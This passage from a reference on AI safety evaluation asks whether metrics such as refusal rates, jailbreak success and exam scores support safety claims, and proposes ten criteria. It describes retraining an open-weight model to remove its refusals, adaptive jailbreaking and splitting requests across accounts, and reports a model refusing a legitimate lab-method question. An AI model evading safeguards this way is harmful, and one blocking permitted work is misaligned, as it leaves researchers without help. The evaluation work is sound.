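In the clearest cases where a number changed a decision, its use was fairly sensible. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because the filters were stopping too many harmless requests. The borrowed metric here, the false positive rate, suits the decision because a company can measure it on ordinary traffic.

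SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes another such decision. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested an early version of the model with its external filters switched off. The model rarely refused to help people evade screening, the checks meant to stop them from obtaining dangerous biological material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had already refused these requests, so the change added a second layer of protection. As with a patched jailbreak, a test with new requests would be better evidence of a general improvement.

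None of these cases shows a company releasing a dangerous model because it misread a borrowed metric. That risk is an inference from the wording of safety claims and the weaknesses of the metrics. Direct evidence would be hard to find even if such mistakes were common, because companies publish their results and decisions but rarely reveal how much each result influenced the decisions.

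## How can one check that a metric fits the intended guarantee?

Researchers have published several frameworks for checking whether an AI test measures what people say it measures. Most apply to any kind of test and leave the threat model to the evaluator. To judge a borrowed privacy or security metric, an evaluator also has to compare the attacker in the test with the attacker in the safety claim.

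### What the published frameworks add

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that social scientists use to measure contested ideas such as democracy. The method separates a broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. An evaluator measuring how often a chatbot demeans social groups might define demeaning text by certain patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, and write instructions for people who count those patterns. One critic might object that the definition leaves out slurs, and another that a software bug drops one pattern from the total. Fixing the bug would not answer the first objection. Jailbreak researchers can use the same method to separate disputes about what counts as harm from disputes about a judge's accuracy.

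Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for validity, including whether the results agree with other tests of the same thing and whether they predict events outside the test. They also say that evaluators must recheck validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context, which is the most important rule for borrowed metrics. Some kinds of evidence may be unavailable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out comparison with a validated standard, because none exists for properties like a model's awareness of its situation.

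*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. The creators of 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review ends with eight recommendations and a checklist, which the researchers try out on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This example shows that a score can be good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broader one. The researchers consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they would want more justification before anyone used it to measure logical reasoning.

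Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, applied ideas from safety engineering to 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81 per cent test only for risks their designers already knew about, 79 per cent rely on pass or fail rates, and 68 per cent use isolated single-turn exchanges. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels. One researcher did the initial coding and another reviewed it, and the paper describes the counts as indicative.

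One of their ten recommendations is to weight failure rates by how often people make each kind of request:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The table applies this formula to the paper's figures for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. The last two results differ from the published ones because the paper appears to have swapped the query shares for violence and sexual content in its calculation.

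| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The refusal rates look similar, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. This weighting suits common harms, but requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are so rare that they would barely affect the total. An evaluator therefore also has to account for severity, which Yu and colleagues cover in a separate recommendation.

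Their checklist has 37 items, each labelled with the effort it takes. They used it to audit AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and judged that it fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and failed 15. The benchmark's strengths included a clear account of whose values it reflects. One weakness was that it reported refusal rates without confidence intervals.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) recommends asking whether a measurement is defined for the case at hand before calculating it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", in which an institution has to support each important claim, limit how far people rely on it, and allow others to challenge it. It also warns against averaging a serious weakness into a single risk score. For particular metrics, evaluators can also use Chouldechova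 and colleagues' two requirements for comparing attack success rates, Feng and colleagues' two principles for testing unlearning, and Clymer and colleagues' safety case for misuse.

### Ten criteria

The criteria below are this reference's own synthesis of that work and the evidence on individual metrics. Nobody has yet tested them as a set.

| Criterion | Question to ask | Evidence that answers it | What failing means for the claim |
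|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the guarantee in one sentence | What will not happen, and under what conditions? | A sentence specific enough for a critic to prove wrong | No metric can support it yet |
| 2. Name the source of harm | Who or what would cause the harm, and why? | A description of each attacker, or of the model's own conduct, with a list of exclusions | The claim covers only the sources tested |
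| 3. Match the failure event | Does the metric record a failure when the harm occurs, and only then? | Expert review of recorded failures and of recorded successes | The metric cannot support the claim, however good the score |
| 4. Match access, budget and adaptivity | Did the testers have at least the access, time, money and knowledge of real attackers? | A record of what the testers had and tried | The claim covers only weaker attackers |
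| 5. Match the unit and the aggregation | Does the number count what the claim is about, such as people, attempts or years? | The counting rule, and separate results for each group and task | The evaluator has to recalculate, or state the claim in the metric's own unit |
| 6. Justify the baseline | What could the same person do without this system? | Results for people using the existing alternatives | The claim can describe behaviour but not added risk |
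| 7. Check combined and repeated use | Does the result hold over many attempts, answers, users and systems? | Tests that combine them, or a calculation with stated assumptions | The claim covers only isolated use |
| 8. State which way the metric errs | Do its likely mistakes make the system look safer or more dangerous? | Measured error rates and a list of known gaps | Nobody can treat the result as an upper or lower limit |
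| 9. Test the metric on known cases | Does it separate a system known to be unsafe from one known to be safe? | The same test on both systems | A good score may mean nothing |
| 10. Set the conditions for expiry | What change would make the result out of date? | A list of changes that require a new test, and a person responsible for it | The claim covers only the tested version on the test date |

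The evaluator first states the guarantee, names the source of harm and checks the failure event, because these steps require no experiments. The evaluator can then reject a metric that records the wrong event before running any tests. Membership inference, for example, records the wrong event for a claim about dangerous knowledge, and a larger sample or a stronger attacker would not fix this.

It is easy to miss that a metric uses the wrong unit for the claim it supports. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 had the same rate of failure to meet the researchers' standard, 12.5 per cent. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers estimated that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The failure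 rate suits a claim about how well a model responds, but the estimated burden is the better fit for its effect on a population.

Known cases can reveal that a respectable-looking score is empty. Suppose an unlearned model scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. Guessing scores 25 per cent, and Zephyr-7B scored 64.4 per cent before unlearning, so the model seems to have kept about half of its knowledge:

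(46 − 25) / (64.4 − 25) ≈ 0.53

A program that always picks the longest option also scores 46 per cent, without knowing any biology. The score is therefore compatible with complete removal of the biology knowledge, and the evaluator needs better questions before drawing a conclusion. This check is harder for deception detectors, because evaluators have no confirmed example of a hidden aim that nobody planted.

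### An open-weight model and biological weapons

Suppose a developer says that an open-weight model "gives no useful help with biological weapons". The best public evidence for such a claim concerns OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025. Before its release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

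The claim is too vague to test because almost any fact about biology could be useful to someone. A better version, suggested by OpenAI's own threshold for high risk, is that the model does not give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that enables them to create known biological threats.

Evaluators also need to consider people other than novices. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download. The developer therefore has to consider what a novice could do with a version that an expert has altered. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting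 separately how much the model helps each group. It notes that a well-resourced group may gain less in relative terms, although a small gain could matter more in absolute terms.

The failure event rules out several metrics. The released gpt-oss scored about zero on written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. Further training reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the version retrained for biology then scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20 per cent. A refusal rate would not have revealed this ability. Membership inference and retraining equivalence also fail, because they test for traces of particular records.

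Exam scores fit better, but they don't measure practical help. In a trial on computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a physical laboratory, where language models helped novices grow cells faster and in fewer attempts. Participants in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual language model. The paper warns that knowledge tests may overstate how much models help in a laboratory.

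Wallace and colleagues come close to matching the attacker's access and budget. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist biological data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. This covers most people who might download it. They acknowledge that their training data were limited, that they used simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also trained the model on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so its WMDP score could no longer serve as a test.

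The developer has to decide whether the unit is a question, a stage of an attack or a person who succeeds. The retrained gpt-oss did very well on written questions about biology but remained below the expert baseline at finding errors in laboratory protocols, a difference that an average would hide. In the computer-based trial, novices with language models did much better overall than novices without them, but the two groups' scores were statistically similar on a test of long-form virology questions. A developer should therefore report each task separately and explain which ones an attacker could not avoid.

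The baseline for an open-weight release is usually what people can already get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to that baseline. Retrained gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one biology test and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. The other open-weight models weren't retrained in an equivalent way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues caution that developers must also consider absolute risk.

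Repeated releases show why. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 per cent compared with the model before it, every developer could call the increase small. After ten releases, the chance would be about 2.6 times the original:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

People can also give a model hazardous papers that were not in its training data, so the developer has to test the model with search tools and relevant documents.

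Exams can overstate how much practical help a model gives, and a failed attempt to improve the model can understate what a better-equipped attacker would achieve. The developer can't present the combined result as an upper limit unless it shows that the overstatement is larger than the understatement.

For a known unsafe case, the developer could use a model without safeguards that has helped novices with harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. The safe case could be a model that gave novices no such help in the same trial. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, and compared the results with those of people with doctorates in biology. These comparisons are informative, but OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold, so scoring below o3 is evidence of lower risk only if that judgement was right.

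The evidence also goes out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data or methods, the model's tools, or how it releases the model. For weights that are already public, better attack methods and newly available data should also trigger a test, although the developer can't recall the copies. The baseline also changes as new open-weight models come out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this open-weight Chinese model had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out more than two years after GPT-4 and long after the models that Wallace and colleagues used for comparison.

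| Metric | Verdict | Narrower claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference or retraining equivalence | Fails: wrong failure event | The model no longer reflects certain documents |
| Refusal rate | Fails: anyone can retrain the model | The unmodified model refuses these requests |
| Exam score before retraining | Fails: assumes an attacker who changes nothing | The unmodified model has a stated level of knowledge on this exam |
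| Exam score after retraining | Partly fits | Under the stated budget and data, the model does no better than certain available models |
| Laboratory trial of novices with a retrained model | Fits best, within its limits | Novices gained no more than a stated amount on these tasks |

None of these metrics supports "no useful help". If the exam scores after retraining were good, the developer could write:

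> In May 2026, our specialists retrained the model for biology with $2 million of computing and the data listed here. On four written tests, it did no better than the listed models, which are already public. We did not test laboratory work. Better data or methods might have produced higher scores.

In its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment, NIST (2026) also noted that its safeguard tests covered only prompt-based jailbreaks, and that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards however well the model does on those tests.

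### A hosted assistant and misuse

Suppose another developer says that its hosted assistant "resists misuse", and supports this with a 98 per cent refusal rate. It also reports that experts attacked the assistant for 2,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Meta claimed the same refusal rate for bioweapons requests when it released Muse Spark in April 2026, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026).

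"Misuse" covers everything from insulting messages to weapons, so the developer needs at least two guarantees. One could be an average-case limit on how often the assistant writes harassment in ordinary use. The other could be that a novice with a normal account can't get detailed answers to most of the questions involved in making a biological weapon, and that claim needs worst-case evidence.

For the guarantee about weapons, the source of harm is a customer who sends prompts and may have found a jailbreak or received one from an expert. The claim should be explicit about whether it also covers stolen accounts, customers who can fine-tune the model, and employees who can switch off safeguards.

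A model can refuse a request without preventing any harm. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a laboratory method for clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all the other models answered. The test was informal and used a single prompt, but it shows how a refusal can block legitimate work. If the question were on a list of dangerous requests, the refusal would improve the model's score without making anyone safer.

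The 98 per cent rate is weak evidence of resistance to attackers if the evaluator sent each request only once, in plain words. Real attackers can rephrase a request, study the assistant's replies and use published jailbreaks. The 2,000 hours are better evidence for this criterion if the testers knew how the safeguards worked and could adapt their attacks. The developer also has to say whether it banned testers' accounts as it would ban a customer's.

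The unit matters here because, as with other success rates, a 2 per cent failure rate can describe an assistant that always answers the same 2 of 100 requests or one that answers every request 2 per cent of the time. After 50 independent attempts at each request, an attacker would still have only 2 answers from the first assistant but about 64 from the second:

100 × (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) ≈ 64

The developer can distinguish between them by repeating the requests and reporting the results for each request. It should also report the results by topic, since two answers about weapons may matter more than 20 about insults.

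The developer should compare its assistant with a baseline of web searches and open-weight models. In bede.im's comparison, an expert gave 85 per cent to the best two open-weight answers and 75 per cent to the answer from Claude Opus 5. If attackers could get equally good answers elsewhere, blocking the assistant's answers would do little to reduce the overall danger. The developer could still say that its safeguards withstood certain attacks, but to claim that they reduced harm, it would need to compare people with and without the assistant.

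To test combined use, a developer has to let people split a dangerous request across several conversations and accounts, and pass harmless-looking answers to a weaker model. The developer also has to assume that people share successful jailbreaks.

A judge that mistakes harmless replies for dangerous ones makes the assistant look less safe, and missed attacks make it look safer. Missed attacks probably matter more for the guarantee about weapons, because the testers can't try everything. If testers succeed at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without a success shows with 95 per cent confidence only that they would succeed less than about once every 670 hours.

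For a hosted assistant, an evaluator can easily test the metric on systems known to be unsafe or safe. Running the attacks on the same model with its safeguards off should produce many successes. The evaluator can also run them on a program that refuses every request, where any success the judge records is an error. This program would have a refusal rate of 100 per cent, so the refusal rate alone cannot show that an assistant is useful. The evaluator should also include replies that sound cooperative but contain nothing dangerous, because judges often misclassify these.

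The result should expire when the developer changes the model, its filters or its tools, or starts selling fine-tuning. A public jailbreak should also trigger a new test. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, this developer can restrict access while it investigates, so the claim can include a commitment to restrict access within a stated time.

| Metric | Verdict | Narrower claim it supports |
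|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on plain requests | Fails for determined attackers | The assistant usually refuses these requests when someone asks once |
| Success rate on a fixed list of jailbreaks | Fails for new attacks | The safeguards stop a stated share of known attacks |
| Hours of adaptive attack | Partly fits the guarantee about weapons | People with stated skills did not succeed within a stated effort |
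| Harassment rate on a sample of real conversations | Fits ordinary use | The assistant wrote harassment at a stated rate during the sample period |
| Harm estimate with and without the assistant | Fits best if its inputs are sound | The assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm |

With the evidence it has, the developer could write:

> In October 2026, 40 specialists who knew how our safeguards work spent 2,000 hours attacking the assistant through ordinary accounts. None got detailed answers to more than half of our 20 test questions about biological weapons. The test did not cover fine-tuning or stolen accounts. We will repeat the test after any major change and restrict access within one day of confirming a universal jailbreak.

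The developer should report harassment separately, with the number of conversations it sampled and the reviewers' error rate. Neither statement would justify the original claim that the assistant resists misuse in general.

### Cost, guesswork and box-ticking

Applying all ten criteria to every metric would take a lot of resources. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommended evaluation practices from 52 studies, and no developer is likely to follow them all. Yu and colleagues warn that the more demanding parts of their checklist could widen the gap between rich and poor research groups.

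Developers can save effort by matching the amount of checking to the possible harm. A wrong claim about insulting messages is easier to correct than a wrong claim about weapons, and Wallach and colleagues call for stronger evidence when the stakes are high. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, but they recommend that evaluators publish a reason for each item they skip. A small research group could likewise state that it had no money for a laboratory trial, so that readers would know not to draw conclusions about laboratory work.

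A threat model is worth writing down even if it is a guess, as it often is for new systems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models alone. A metric depends on assumptions about attackers whether or not anyone states them, and critics can correct only the assumptions they can see. An evaluator can also repeat the analysis with several kinds of attacker. If the assistant meets its guarantee against novices but not against trained scientists, the developer can limit the claim to novices. If a small change in one guess reverses the conclusion, the evidence is too weak for a firm claim.

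A partial test can still rule out bad systems. Suppose 30 of 100 candidate systems are unsafe, and a simple test rejects 24 of them along with 7 of the 70 safe ones. Of the 69 systems that pass, 6 are unsafe, so the test has reduced the unsafe share from 30 to about 9 per cent and is well worth running. However, any system that passes could still be one of those six, which might be the ones with the least obvious faults. The criteria allow this use as long as the developer says only that the system has passed a first check.

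The most serious practical danger is that the criteria become a formality. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes how measurement fails when people use data gathered for one purpose as evidence for a different claim. A completed checklist could fail in the same way, because it would show only that someone had filled in a form, and the company might present it as proof that the model is safe.

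Independent reviewers would make this less likely, especially if they could see the raw results and publish their disagreements. The audit of AIR 2024 is a modest example, since outsiders applied the checklist and found more items missing than fully met. A company could also decide in advance which failures would delay a release, because the exercise would have little value if no answer to the ten questions could change that decision.

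### Would the criteria improve decisions?

Better measurement may not lead to better decisions. Wallach and colleagues explicitly decline to promise that it will, and a company may ignore a sound warning for commercial reasons. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the ten criteria help.

Researchers could test the criteria by giving two groups of reviewers the same test results for a set of systems and asking which safety claims they would accept. Only one group would use the criteria. The researchers would need to know from later or more thorough tests which claims were true. The criteria would be useful if the group using them rejected more false claims without rejecting many more true ones. Rejected true claims must be counted because reviewers could reject every false claim by rejecting all claims.

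Testing the criteria on past cases could take less work. Reviewers who had not seen Nasr and colleagues' attacks on 12 published defences could apply the criteria to the original papers and predict which defences would fail. The set would also have to include defences that have withstood serious adaptive attacks, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by predicting failure every time.

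Such studies should also measure whether reviewers agree. When Bean and colleagues had two experts review the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If agreement on the ten criteria were much lower, a developer could choose a lenient reviewer. The strongest evidence would come from actual releases. Companies would need to record their claims and expiry conditions in advance, and outsiders would later need to measure how many claims had failed, how much harm resulted, and how often a warning had changed the decision.
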